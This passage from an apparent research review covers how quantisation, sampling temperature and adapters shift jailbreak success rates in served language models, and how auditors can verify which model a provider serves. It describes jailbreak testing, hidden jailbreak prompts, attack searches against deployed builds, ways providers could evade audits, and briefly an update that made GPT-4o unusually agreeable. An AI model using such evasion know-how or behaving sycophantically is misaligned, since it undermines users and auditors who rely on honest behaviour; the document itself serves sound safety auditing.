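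In *TempQuant*, Athmaram, Ma and Rao (2026) found that a 3-bit copy of Qwen3-4B sampled at a temperature of 0.6 had probabilities as spread out, on average, as the original's at 0.74. Random noise of the same size did not have this effect. Lowering the temperature brought the copy closer to the original for most tokens, where the top choice stayed the same, but raising it tended to help for the small share where the top choice changed.

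The quantised copy's accuracy on a maths benchmark depended heavily on the sampling settings. It scored 23.7% at the usual temperature of 0.6 with top-p at 0.95, and 51.0% at 1.01 with top-p switched off. The lower score was largely due to the copy repeating itself until it reached the output length limit. The original's accuracy hardly changed with temperature. An operator therefore has good reason to sample a quantised copy at a higher temperature than anyone used to test the original. In the invented example, that change would raise the quantised copy's compliance from 16% to 27%.

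Serving software can remove some of this risk. The method in *Refusal-Gated Decoding* first generates a greedy reply, returns it if it begins as a refusal, and samples only if it doesn't. This would reduce every figure in the table to zero, but it would not help where rounding had already made the compliant token the most likely.

### Nine models, three precisions, six temperatures

In June 2026, Prasad and Pal published a factorial experiment, testing every quantisation level at every temperature. They ran nine instruction-tuned models from six families at 16 bits, in 8-bit GPTQ and in 4-bit AWQ, and sampled at six temperatures from 0 to 1. They report 161 of the 162 possible configurations, with 2,000 replies for each, or about 322,000 in total. A panel of six models judged the replies.

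Quantisation to 4 bits left the attack success rate unchanged or lowered it in seven of the nine models. The clear exception was SmolLM3-3B, the weakest model to begin with, whose rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%. That rise adds less than two points to the nine-model average, and small falls in other models could cancel it, so someone who runs SmolLM3-3B could not tell from the average how much quantisation weakened it.

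This design changed the number of bits and the rounding method together, so its 4-bit results are specific to AWQ. In Kaya's tests, AWQ barely changed Llama-3.2-3B's compliance with jailbreaks, although two other 4-bit formats lowered it. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) studies prediction sets, not safety, but its controls are a useful example. It crossed three precisions with temperature while holding the checkpoint, prompt template and test questions fixed.

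Temperature had a larger effect on consistency than on the average success rate. Prasad and Pal measured consistency with a flip rate, which reached 53.0% among the vulnerable models at a temperature of 1, even where the average success rate changed only modestly. In an earlier study, Larsen counted a prompt as flipped if the model refused it in some sampling runs and complied in others. If Prasad and Pal used the same definition, whether a model complied varied between runs for more than half the prompts.

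A flip rate also depends on the number of replies per prompt. If a model complies with every request 10% of the time, 18% of prompts will get mixed labels from two replies, 41% from five and 88% from twenty. Flip rates from two studies are therefore comparable only if both sampled the same number of replies per prompt.

### What the compounding index can and can't rule out

Prasad and Pal calculated a Compound Degradation Index to test whether quantisation and temperature amplified each other's effects. Its values ran from −0.195 to +0.045 and were mostly sub-additive, meaning that the two together usually did less damage than the sum of their separate effects. Prasad and Pal conclude that there is no systematic "double penalty".

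The interaction formula above is read the same way, with zero meaning that the effects add up. If the index uses the same scale, the combined effect in the worst case exceeded the sum of the separate effects by 4.5 points, far less than the 22 points in the invented example. Chance could produce much of that excess, because an interaction combines four measured rates and so has about twice the standard error of a single rate. With 2,000 independent replies per configuration and success rates near 20%, the 95% margin is about 3.5 points either way, and the largest of many such estimates will often fall outside that margin by chance.

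A negative index doesn't mean that the combination is safe. Suppose the original refuses everything, quantisation alone breaks 20% of requests, and sampling alone also breaks 20%:

| Requests that the two changes break | Broken by both together | Interaction |
|---|---|---|
| The same ones | 20% | −0.20 |
| Unrelated | 36% | −0.04 |
| Entirely different ones | 40% | 0 |

In the last two rows the combined configuration fails almost twice as often as either change alone, yet the index is zero or below.

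Quantisation and sampling probably affect many of the same decisions, because both tend to change those that were already close. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) tested this on two models that make decisions about fixed questions. In one of them, the original model's top answer had a probability below 0.7 on 16.3% of questions, and those questions accounted for 86% of the decisions that a 4-bit NVFP4 copy changed. Where the original was at least 90% confident, the copy changed only 11 of 18,125 decisions. Sampled answers also vary most on questions where the model is uncertain.

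*QuantiBias* (2026) expresses this in terms of margins. If rounding adds random noise with standard deviation σ to a gap of m, the chance that the gap reverses is Φ(−m/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 1, a gap of 3 reverses about 0.1% of the time and a gap of 0.5 about 31%. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026) found the predicted pattern in models that operate software tools. Quantised copies mostly made the originals' occasional mistakes more often, and only 0.18% of their failures were new.

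This would explain why SmolLM3-3B, which already had the highest failure rate, deteriorated most. But the explanation assumes that rounding error has no consistent direction, and Kaya's controls suggest that the error in a particular build can push refusals consistently one way. A high failure rate at full precision is a reason to expect trouble after quantisation, but a low rate is weaker evidence of safety.

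### Smaller tests of precision with sampling

Quantisation may make individual replies less predictable even where the average hardly moves. Kaya sampled three replies per prompt and found that the average variance of the label rose from 0.075 to 0.103 when Qwen2.5-3B was quantised to 4 bits, but did not clearly rise in Llama-3.2-3B.

Temperature also interacts with other parts of the configuration. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* tested models with different personas. One attack's success rate varied most between personas at temperature 0, and the differences shrank as the temperature rose. Testing only at temperature 1 would have understated how much the persona mattered.

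The number of attempts can also create or hide an interaction. In the invented example at temperature 1, at least one of ten attempts succeeds 38% of the time at full precision and 96% after rounding, a much wider gap than with one attempt. With 100 attempts, the figures are 99% and almost 100%, so the gap nearly disappears.

*Stochastic Monkeys at Play* (2024) gave each model 25 randomly altered versions of a request, with greedy decoding. Llama 3, Llama 3.1, Mistral, Phi and Vicuna models became noticeably less safe with 4-bit weights. Qwen 2 7B seemed to become safer, possibly because its replies had got worse. These results are less reassuring than Prasad and Pal's, perhaps partly because of the repeated attempts, but the models and rounding methods also differ.

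### Adapters are the least studied part

Few studies examine adapters and quantisation together, and most of those measure accuracy. *On-the-Fly Adaptation to Quantization* (2025) found that one adapter shared across several quantisation settings was much less accurate than adapters trained separately for each. The two are often linked by design, because developers can train an adapter to offset the rounding error of a particular quantised base model (*Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models*, 2026). *Replacing thinking with tool usage enables reasoning in small language models* (2025) kept its adapters separate because naively merging them into a 4-bit model is known to lower performance.

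*The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) compared general models with medically trained ones. With 4-bit GPTQ, one medical model, BioMistral-7B, lost 19.7% on one set of exam questions, while another, Meditron-7B, lost nothing. The general models fell in between. The models differ in much more than their medical training, so the comparison can't show what that training contributed.

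The best evidence on safety is still the work by Li and colleagues on ordinary adapters with quantised base models, which found uneven effects. Damage from fine-tuning and quantisation need not accumulate. *Q-realign* (2026) uses the quantisation step to restore safety lost in fine-tuning, and reports doing so for a 7-billion-parameter model in 40 minutes on one consumer graphics card.

No published study appears to have measured refusals while varying both ordinary adapters and sampling settings. The combination is a plausible concern because an adapter, like rounding, can narrow the gap between refusing and complying, but nobody has measured how often this happens. An auditor who needs to know how a particular adapter behaves at a particular temperature has to test that combination.

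### Choosing which combinations to test

An operator might use three precisions, six temperatures and twenty adapters, with at most one adapter loaded at a time. The base model can also run without an adapter, so there are 3 × 6 × 21 = 378 configurations. A full factorial test runs all of them and can estimate every interaction.

A *covering array* is a shorter list of configurations that includes every combination of values for any few settings. Software testers use these arrays to look for faults that appear only when particular options are combined. A pairwise array includes every pair of values from any two settings. In an example from *FairSense* (2025), 12 configurations cover all the pairs among ten yes-or-no settings, while testing every full combination would take 1,024.

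The saving is smaller here. Each test can cover only one pairing of temperature and adapter state, and there are 6 × 21 = 126 of those, so a pairwise list needs at least 126 tests. It turns out that 126 are enough. If the adapter states are numbered from 0 to 20, the temperatures from 0 to 5 and the precisions from 0 to 2, each test can use the precision whose number is the remainder when the sum of its adapter and temperature numbers is divided by 3. Every adapter state is then paired with every precision twice, and every temperature with every precision seven times.

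The shorter list requires fewer replies but the same number of builds, because it still includes all 63 pairings of precision and adapter. It also allows for only one build per pairing, although merging the adapter before or after quantisation can produce different builds. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) lists programs, including ACTS and PICT, that generate covering arrays for less regular cases. The tester can add constraints to exclude combinations that the operator doesn't allow.

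Pairwise coverage can miss a failure that needs three settings at once. Suppose the logit gap between the refusing and complying tokens is 4, and that 4-bit rounding and a certain adapter each cut it by 1. The operator uses top-p sampling at 0.9 and temperatures of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. With either change alone, the refusing token has at least 95% of the probability at every temperature, so top-p removes the complying token. With both changes, the refusing token still has 92% at a temperature of 0.8, but only 88% at 1, where top-p keeps the complying token and the model complies 12% of the time. This happens in only one of the 378 configurations. The pairwise list includes only a third of the three-way combinations, so it would probably leave this one out.

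*Determining Covering Array Numbers via Balanced Covering Arrays* (2025) notes that in some software, testing every combination of values for each group of four to six settings comes close to exhaustive testing. With only three settings, testing every combination for a group of three means running all 378 combinations.

Software faults also tend to be easier to recognise than lost refusals, because a single crash reveals a fault, while measuring a model's failure rate takes many requests. With 100 requests per configuration and a success rate of 10%, the 95% margin of error is about six percentage points either way. A covering array with that many requests per configuration can find large failures but will miss modest ones, even in the configurations it includes.

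If the operator uses one fixed configuration, the auditor should test that configuration. A pairwise test would spread 12,600 replies over 126 configurations. The same number of replies would allow 126 attempts at each of 100 requests in the deployed configuration, which is enough to measure ASR@100 directly. If a request gets no harmful reply in 126 attempts, its chance of getting one is probably below about 2.4% per attempt.

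The same applies to a handful of known configurations, or to one that handles nearly all the traffic. Pairwise testing makes more sense when customers can choose the adapter and temperature, because nobody knows in advance which combinations will matter. Even then, the auditor should also test the most common combinations and any that pair a build with weak refusals with a high temperature.

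## Can an auditor tell which model is being served?

An auditor can only partly tell which model is being served. If a model's weights are public, the auditor can compare the service's replies with those of a genuine copy. Such tests often detect a different model or a hidden system prompt, but they are less reliable at detecting 4-bit quantisation and hardly ever detect 8-bit quantisation. If the weights are secret, the auditor has no genuine copy and depends on what the provider reveals. Even a correct robustness test of a named model may therefore show little about the service that users reach under that name.

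### What can change behind a name

Most people use large models through an API, an interface that sends their prompt to someone else's computers and returns a reply. The provider, which may be the model's developer or a separate hosting company, chooses the weights, precision, system prompt, filters and sampling settings. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) uses its title as a term for changes that affect users but that the provider doesn't disclose.

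The same model name can cover different systems. Abraham and Bucknall found that DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in nineteen months. Microsoft's Azure adds a content filter to OpenAI models by default, but OpenAI's own API does not. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o unusually agreeable, then withdrew the update within four days. Ristea and Mavroudis point out in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) that the model's name stayed the same throughout, so users couldn't tell which version they had.

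Users can't always control the sampling settings either. In *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026), two OpenAI models and two Claude models rejected any request that set a temperature, and Gemini models accepted the setting but ignored it. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) classified 36 services that host two open-weight models. Six appeared to ignore the requested temperature, eight used 4-bit floating-point weights, and two added their own system prompt.

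A post on the forum LessWrong, *the name is not the model*, shows how much this can matter for safety. Its author sent 100 harmful requests to gemini-3.1-pro-preview through both Google's API and OpenRouter, a company that forwards requests to various hosts. Eleven language models judged the replies. By their median rating, 12% of the replies through Google's API were harmful, compared with 57% through OpenRouter.

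Two routes within OpenRouter reported the same dated version of the model, but one complied with about 27% of the requests and the other with a few percent. On another measure, compliance under that version label fell from 57% to 19% over twelve days. The prompts told the model to be as helpful as possible, so these rates don't describe ordinary use, and the test covers only one model. The gaps are too large to be due to chance, but their cause could be different weights, a hidden prompt or some other setting.

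### The missing link in public documents

*The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, examined whether outsiders can connect a published safety evaluation to a live service. It reviewed public documentation from 13 providers, seven of them developers and six of them hosts. Its chain-of-custody criterion has three elements:

- a versioned name for the exact model that the provider evaluated;
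- an identifier, visible through the API, for the version that answers a request;
- a clear account of which changes in behaviour lead to a new evaluation or narrow the earlier safety claims.

No provider met the full criterion. The paper also tested some live services and found that behaviour varied between hosts of DeepSeek V3 and between languages within one deployment. Without a complete chain, outsiders cannot attribute such differences to a particular cause.

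Abraham and Bucknall's separate review of nine developers and seven hosts shows which links are most often missing:

| Public information | Developers that provide it |
|---|---|
| Versioned or dated model names | 9 of 9 |
| Numerical safety results | 7 of 9 |
| Instructions for selecting a fixed version | 5 of 9 |
| The exact version that the safety evaluation tested | 1 of 9 |
| A way to check that a reply came from that version | 0 of 9 |

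Most developers publish evaluations but don't link the results to the models they serve. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5, for example, gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" but doesn't link that name to "gpt-5-2025-08-07", the name used in its API. Only Anthropic named the version it had tested, but some of its results were the highest scores from several internal versions, including some without safeguards.

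Of the seven hosts, only Together AI disclosed how it had quantised its models. One person scored all the documents and a co-author checked the evidence. When an item is missing from the documents, outsiders can't check it, although the provider may have internal records.

Ferrara (2026) argues in *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship* that people treat evaluations of a full-precision model as if they covered quantised versions that were never tested. Even stating the nominal precision may not be enough, because such labels understated the real compression by a factor of 3 to 14 in the cases Ferrara examined. Ferrara wants every evaluation to state the precision and configuration tested.

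Ferrara's experiments concern social bias and provide little evidence about jailbreaks. The quantised models still refused harmful requests and chose unbiased answers in multiple-choice tests, but they produced stereotypes in 24% to 27% of open-ended answers. That share hardly changed with the level of compression, and Ferrara accepts that it is uncertain whether more compression increases bias. The argument about inherited evaluations doesn't depend on this, because other experiments have found that quantisation can raise or lower refusal rates.

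### Why simple checks fail

Comparing a service's score on a public benchmark with the published score rarely reveals quantisation, as *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) shows. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, Llama-3-70B scored 78.17% at full precision and 77.84% in FP8. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap that small, an auditor would need about 250,000 questions for each version, if the two versions answered different questions.

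A larger drop in score would still be ambiguous, because an undisclosed increase in temperature can also cause one. A dishonest provider could also recognise benchmark questions and send only those to the full-precision model.

Cai and colleagues tried other simple checks with no more success. They trained classifiers to tell the original models' text from the 8-bit models' text, and the classifiers were right about 50% of the time, no better than guessing. Asking the models about themselves revealed at most their family and developer. Questions about size or precision got reliable answers less than 5% of the time.

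An auditor could also set the temperature to 0 and check whether the service and a local copy of the model give identical replies. Cai and colleagues tried this with 100 prompts on two models, and the hosts' replies never exactly matched those from the local copies. Differences in software explain some of the mismatch, but a single service can also give different replies to the same prompt, even at temperature 0.

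### Why replies vary at temperature 0

Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces this variation to batching, in which a server processes several users' requests together to save time. Batching can change the order in which the computer adds numbers, and because the computer rounds after each addition, a different order can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0 because the computer rounds away the 0.1, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1.

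The software often adds numbers in a different order when the batch size changes, and the batch size depends on how many other people are using the service. The model's logits therefore change slightly with traffic, enough to alter a reply where two tokens are nearly tied. Rerunning the same batch normally gives the same result, but a user can't see or control the batch.

Thinking Machines, an AI company, asked Qwen3-235B the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different replies. All the replies shared their first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". With software that always adds numbers in the same order, all 1,000 replies were identical. That software was slower, and even an improved version took 42 seconds in a speed test on a smaller model for work that normally took 26.

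Batching seldom changes whether a model refuses. Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, tested three small models, and automatic scoring found that batching changed 0.51% of safety labels. Kadadekar read 63 of the apparent changes and judged only 17 to be real, which put the true rate at about 0.16%. In a rerun of 55 of the affected prompts, 22 changed label again with the standard software and none did with the fixed-order software.

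A different reply at temperature 0 therefore does not prove that the provider has changed the model. A few identical replies don't prove much either, since five in a row are compatible with a chance of up to 45% that any one reply would differ. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) instead defines a stable service as one whose replies to fixed prompts keep the same distribution. Testing for this requires many replies and a statistical comparison.

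### Comparing a service with a genuine copy

Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, propose a comparison that needs only one reply per prompt from the service. The auditor must have the model's weights and know the service's sampling settings. The test works as follows:

1. The auditor sends 100 ordinary prompts to the service, once each, and generates 100 replies to each prompt with the genuine copy.
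2. The genuine copy scores every reply. At each position it ranks the whole vocabulary from most to least probable, and the score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the tokens in the reply. A reply made up entirely of first choices scores 0.
3. For each prompt, the auditor finds where the service's reply falls among the 100 genuine ones. If 40 of them have lower scores and none ties with it, its position is 0.40.
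4. If the service uses the same model, the 100 positions should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. If it uses another model, they tend to bunch together.

The auditor sorts the n positions from smallest to largest, calls them r₁ to r_n, and measures how uneven they are with the Cramér–von Mises statistic:

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ [(2i − 1)/(2n) − r_i]²

The test flags the service if an honest one would produce a value this large less than 5% of the time. Its *power* is the chance that it flags a service which really has changed. Zhu and colleagues varied the share of requests that went to a substitute from 0% to 100% and averaged the power over that range:

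| Substitute | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.2-3B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit copy | 39% | 64% | 59% |
| 8-bit copy | 5% | 13% | 5% |
| Original with a hidden jailbreak prompt | 86–89% | not tested | about 89% |

The test flagged the 8-bit copies of Gemma and Mistral 5% of the time on average, which is no more often than it is set to flag honest services. It was much better at detecting hidden jailbreak prompts. It also detected LoRA training after a single pass through 500 examples, so it may help reveal an undisclosed adapter.

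Zhu and colleagues also applied the test to commercial hosts. It flagged Llama-3.2-3B in 96% of trials at one host and 99% at another, compared with 9% for the same model on a different type of local GPU. The two hosts' replies clearly differed from those of the genuine copy, but the test results don't show why. The cause could be quantisation, a default prompt or an undocumented sampling setting, and some of these may be legitimate.

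### Allowing for unknown settings

Mei and colleagues designed API-TAIL for services whose sampling settings the auditor doesn't know. It checks whether a provider is secretly sending some requests to a cheaper model. Changing the temperature makes all the replies somewhat more or less probable under the genuine model, whereas a substitute model produces individual replies whose probabilities stand out from the rest.

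The auditor sends 200 ordinary prompts, once each, and has the genuine copy calculate how surprising each reply is. A token's surprisal is s = −log p, where p is its probability at temperature T. H is the average surprisal the model would expect at that position, and σ² is the variance. The score for the whole reply is

z(T) = Σ (s − H) / √(Σ σ²)

with both sums running over the tokens of the reply. The auditor tries temperatures from 0.30 to 1.80 and keeps the one at which the 200 scores add up to nearly zero. This largely cancels any shift that affects all the replies. The auditor then counts the replies that still score above 3.

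To set a limit on such replies, the auditor repeats the procedure on the genuine copy under 16 to 19 acceptable configurations, which vary in temperature, default prompt and repetition penalty. For each configuration, the auditor finds a count that honest audits exceed at most 5% of the time. The highest of these counts becomes the limit, which was between 5 and 8 replies out of 200 in the experiments.

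The next table gives the power of the test on a service that claims to use Qwen3.8-27B but sends 10% of requests to another model:

| Substitute | Replies up to 30 tokens | Replies up to 400 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller relative | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from one host | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer | 42% | 0% |

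The audit detected substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings across both claimed models and all substitutes. The false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 commercial services that Mei and colleagues treated as honest. Once the auditor had set the limit, an audit cost less than $0.16 in API charges, and scoring took two to eight minutes of GPU time.

The last row of the table is a serious exception. With the longer replies, the test almost never detected the previous release from its developer's platform, even when that release handled 25% of requests and the auditor sent 400 prompts.

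Allowing for more configurations usually makes a test less sensitive. When Mei and colleagues recalibrated the rank-based test to accept the same range of settings, it never detected a 10% substitution. API-TAIL avoids much of that loss by fitting the temperature.

API-TAIL counts FP8 and 4-bit integer weights as acceptable configurations, so a pass doesn't show that the service runs at full precision. Services with 4-bit floating-point weights also passed nearly every audit that used short replies. API-TAIL can help establish that a service uses the model it claims, but a robustness auditor still has to ask the provider how it quantised the model.

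A precision label doesn't settle which model is being served. *KBF* (2026) compares services by their errors on a set of probe questions. It singled out one host of DeepSeek-V3.2 as different, although that host had labelled its copy FP8. The result doesn't show whether the label was wrong or something else in the host's system differed.

### What needs the provider's help

All these comparisons need a genuine copy of the model. If the weights are secret, an outsider can still compare a service's replies with its earlier ones, and *ICML Should Treat Hosted LLM APIs as Versioned Dependencies* proposes that researchers publish a small set of such checks with their results. Repeated checks can reveal a change, but they can't show that the service originally matched the evaluated model. Ristea and Mavroudis add that a provider who recognises the test prompts could adjust a new version to answer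 them like the old one.

Version identifiers ought to help, but existing ones are hard to interpret. OpenAI's API has returned a "system fingerprint" with each reply to identify the set-up that produced it. Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 of these over two months for six model names, using the same prompt and seed and a temperature of 0. They received between 37 and 223 different fingerprints per name, and no fingerprint accounted for more than 19% of a name's replies.

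Fingerprints varied even for model names with a fixed date. A new fingerprint might reflect different hardware rather than different weights, but OpenAI doesn't document exactly what it means. OpenAI has since deprecated the fingerprint field and left it out of its newer API.

A file hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents, is more precise. In practice, any change to the file changes the hash. The host Replicate identifies each deployed version by a hash and keeps old versions available, so an auditor can record the hash and return to the same version later. A hash of the weights alone would not change if the provider added a new system prompt or filter. It also can't prove that the provider used that file to answer a particular request.

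Attested hardware can prove which model is being served. It runs the model in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor whose contents the operator can't change without detection. When the service starts, the hardware records which weights and software it has loaded, then signs replies with a key tied to that record. An auditor can test the service, keep the record and later check that replies to users come from the same configuration.

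The slowdown seems manageable. When Cai and colleagues ran Llama-3-8B this way on one GPU, it generated 15% fewer tokens per second with one request at a time and 3% fewer with 64. Ristea and Mavroudis consider the engineering and key management a larger obstacle. The auditor also has to trust the hardware manufacturer and the initial set-up. The record covers only what the protected environment contains, so a filter or router that runs elsewhere could change without affecting the record.

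### Why providers disclose so little

As part of running a service, providers change hardware, spread traffic between machines, improve filters and test updates on some users first. Reporting every change would take work, and many changes have no noticeable effect. Providers may also worry that describing a filter in detail would help people evade it.

Secrecy also protects the model itself. Several large providers restricted a setting called logit bias after researchers showed how to use it to reconstruct a model's full set of token probabilities. Cai and colleagues consider such probabilities the strongest evidence auditors can get from software alone, although they vary somewhat between machines. In March 2025, OpenAI's API returned probabilities for up to 20 tokens at each position, while Anthropic's returned none.

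Hosts can also have a financial motive, since a quantised or smaller model costs less to run and customers may not notice the difference. They have little technical reason to keep precision secret. Abraham and Bucknall point out that Together AI already publishes the precision of individual models, so other hosts could do the same.

Competition also gives providers a reason to restrict outside testing. Of the nine developers that Abraham and Bucknall reviewed, Cohere bans benchmarking in its terms of use, and five others forbid competitive uses in terms that might cover benchmarking. Together AI, the host most open about quantisation, also bans benchmarking. An auditor may therefore need a provider's permission even for a test that requires only ordinary access.

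## How should an auditor test a deployed model?

An auditor should test the exact configuration that people use, and give the original model the same prompts to see what has changed. Replaying known jailbreaks isn't enough, because the deployed build may have weaknesses of its own. The procedure has nine steps:

1. Record the configuration.
2. Describe the attacker, including how many attempts they get.
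3. Choose which configurations to test.
4. Run the original, the deployed build and a null build on the same prompts.
5. Search for new attacks against the deployed build.
6. Draw repeated replies at the deployed sampling settings.
7. Check the judge against human labels.
8. Test whether the build wrongly refuses harmless requests.
9. Report the results, with the counts behind them.

### Before the first prompt

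The auditor should record enough detail for someone else to rebuild the system. The record should include the hash of each weights file and adapter, the quantisation method and any calibration data, each adapter's strength, and whether the operator merged it before or after quantisation. It should also include the system prompt and chat template as the exact text that reaches the model, the sampling settings, the length limit, the serving software and any filters. If a host won't disclose an item, the auditor should mark it as unknown.

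In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science also advises evaluators to record the version of the test code and keep full logs from the model and the judge. The Network, whose ten members include the UK, the US and the EU, warns that quantisation, software bugs or the wrong chat template can degrade a model without anyone noticing. Comparing a few ordinary benchmark scores with published ones can reveal such faults, but it can't show that the model still refuses harmful requests.

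A success rate also needs a description of the attacker. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guide from the US standards agency NIST, suggests comparing the testers' expertise, time and resources with those of a realistic attacker. If the testers have less, the developer can compensate by giving them more access or an easier task.

Account bans make an attacker's effort harder to measure. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) propose switching bans off during the main test and telling testers when the system would have banned them. A separate team measures how long a real attacker would need to get a new account, and the developer adds that time for each ban. The developer can then plot harmful requests answered against time spent, which is more informative than a single percentage.

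Anyone with the weights can remove a downloadable model's safety training, so a test shows only how the build behaves for people who use it as supplied, not what a determined attacker could do.

The auditor should write down what counts as a harmful reply before choosing a judge. Chouldechova and colleagues keep these criteria separate from the judge, which only approximates them. The auditor also needs to adjust the judge's instructions and the attack settings on prompts that are not used in the final test. According to the International Network, tuning a test on the data used for the final result is one of the most common and serious mistakes in measuring capabilities, and auditors can make it in robustness tests too.

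If customers can choose between configurations, the auditor starts with the most common and the riskiest. The auditor can then cover the rest with a pairwise list, a set of configurations in which every pair of setting values appears at least once.

### A paired comparison

The auditor sends the same prompts to the original model, the deployed build and a null build, such as an 8-bit copy running in the same software as the deployed 4-bit one. The null build shows how much the labels vary when the weights barely change. If its success rate differs clearly from the original's, the software or the chat template may be responsible, and the auditor should check both before attributing changes in the deployed build's results to 4-bit rounding.

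Suppose a test of 600 jailbreak prompts gives these invented counts:

| | Deployed build: harmful | Deployed build: not harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Original: harmful | 204 | 36 |
| Original: not harmful | 66 | 294 |

The original gave harmful replies to 240 prompts (40%) and the deployed build to 270 (45%). The builds agreed on 498 prompts, so only the other 102 help show which build is weaker. The original alone gave harmful replies to 36 of these (b), and the deployed build alone to 66 (c).

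McNemar's test asks how likely so uneven a split would be if each of the 102 prompts were equally likely to fall on either side, like a coin toss. The exact two-sided probability is

p = 2 × Σ C(b + c, k) / 2^(b + c)

where the sum runs from k = 0 to the smaller of b and c, and C(b + c, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from b + c. Here p is about 0.004, so chance is an unlikely explanation. If the auditor had ignored the pairing and compared 40% with 45% as two separate samples of 600, p would have been about 0.08, and the usual threshold of 0.05 would have missed the change.

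The size of the shift matters more than p. With churn and shift written as fractions, an approximate interval is

shift ± z × √((churn − shift²) / n)

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval and 1.645 for a 90% one. Churn is 102/600, or 17%, and the shift is 5 points, so the 95% interval runs from 1.7 to 8.3 points.

An auditor who makes several comparisons needs a stricter threshold, because each one is another chance of a false alarm. Kaya used Holm's method. With three comparisons, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.05/3, the next below 0.05/2 and the last below 0.05, and the auditor stops at the first that misses its threshold. Naming one main comparison in advance, normally the original against the deployed build, also helps.

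### "No significant difference" does not mean "equivalent"

A small test can easily miss a real change. To claim that two builds are equivalent, the auditor has to choose the largest acceptable difference, called the equivalence margin, and show that the true difference is probably smaller. The usual method is to check that the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies inside the margin. This amounts to two tests at the 5% level, one against a rise as large as the margin and one against a fall of that size.

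The following invented results all have 17% churn, and the margin is 5 points either way:

| Prompts | Only original harmful | Only deployed harmful | Shift (90% interval) | p | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 11 | +5.0 (−1.7 to +11.7) | 0.33 | Inconclusive |
| 600 | 36 | 66 | +5.0 (+2.3 to +7.7) | 0.004 | Weaker, possibly by more than the margin |
| 600 | 50 | 52 | +0.3 (−2.4 to +3.1) | 0.92 | Equivalent |
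| 3,000 | 225 | 285 | +2.0 (+0.8 to +3.2) | 0.009 | Weaker, but within the margin |

An auditor who looked only at the p-value would clear the build in the first row, even though the attack success rate could have risen by more than 11 points, and would worry more about the last row, where the rise is real but small.

Kaya used an equivalence margin of 5 points. In the supplied-opening test, the 4-bit copies of Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B were equivalent to their originals by the judge's labels, with 90% intervals of −3.0 to +3.0 points and −3.6 to +0.4 points respectively. The human labels covered far fewer replies, and their intervals of −9.1 to +10.7 and −10.8 to +0.3 were too wide to establish equivalence for either model.

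A margin of five percentage points is conventional, but it can be far too generous. If the original model gives harmful replies to 1% of requests, an auditor using that margin would accept a build that gives them to nearly 6%. The auditor should set the margin before seeing the results, based on how much harm an extra failure could do.

### How many prompts?

For a paired test with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the shift if it is real, the number of prompts is roughly

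n = [1.96 × √ψ + 0.84 × √(ψ − δ²)]² / δ²

where ψ is the churn and δ the shift, both as fractions. A 5-point shift with 17% churn needs about 530 prompts. Other cases are:

| Shift to detect | 10% churn | 17% churn | 25% churn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 870 | 1,480 | 2,180 |
| 5 points | 310 | 530 | 780 |
| 10 points | 80 | 130 | 190 |

If the auditor used different prompts for each build, detecting a 5-point shift near a 40% success rate would take about 1,500 prompts per build, or 3,000 replies in total, compared with 1,060 when both builds receive the same prompts. Pairing requires far fewer replies because some prompts are much more effective than others, and this variation largely cancels out.

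Nobody knows the churn in advance, but a trial run gives an estimate. In Kaya's 4-bit copies it ranged from 8.0% to 18.5%.

Showing that two builds are equivalent within 5 points takes slightly more prompts than detecting a 5-point shift. If the builds' true rates are equal and churn is 17%, an auditor needs about 580 prompts for an 80% chance of showing equivalence. Narrowing the margin to 3 points raises that to about 1,600.

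### Attack the deployed build afresh

A jailbreak found by attacking the original model exploits that model's weaknesses. The deployed build may resist it but be vulnerable to another prompt that the search did not cover.

Replaying only the prompts that succeeded on the original model can also make the deployed build look safer than the original when the two are equally safe. Suppose that 1,000 prompts each have a 10% chance of success per reply on both builds. A search tries each prompt once on the original and keeps the 100 or so that work. Only about 10 of these succeed on the deployed build, which looks like a large improvement in safety, but only about 10 would succeed on a second run of the original too.

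The auditor runs the same search for attack prompts, with the same budget, against the original model and the deployed build, then draws new replies from both to all the prompts found. If the prompts found on the deployed build work much better there than on the original, the deployed build has weaknesses that replaying the original's prompts would have missed.

When a search tool can't handle 4-bit files, the auditor can store the rounded weights in a 16-bit file, which keeps the rounding error. Kaya built such copies for two models, and the copies' first output token matched the real 4-bit build's on 100% of prompts for one model and 99.5% for the other. The auditor should still confirm any successful prompt on the deployed build.

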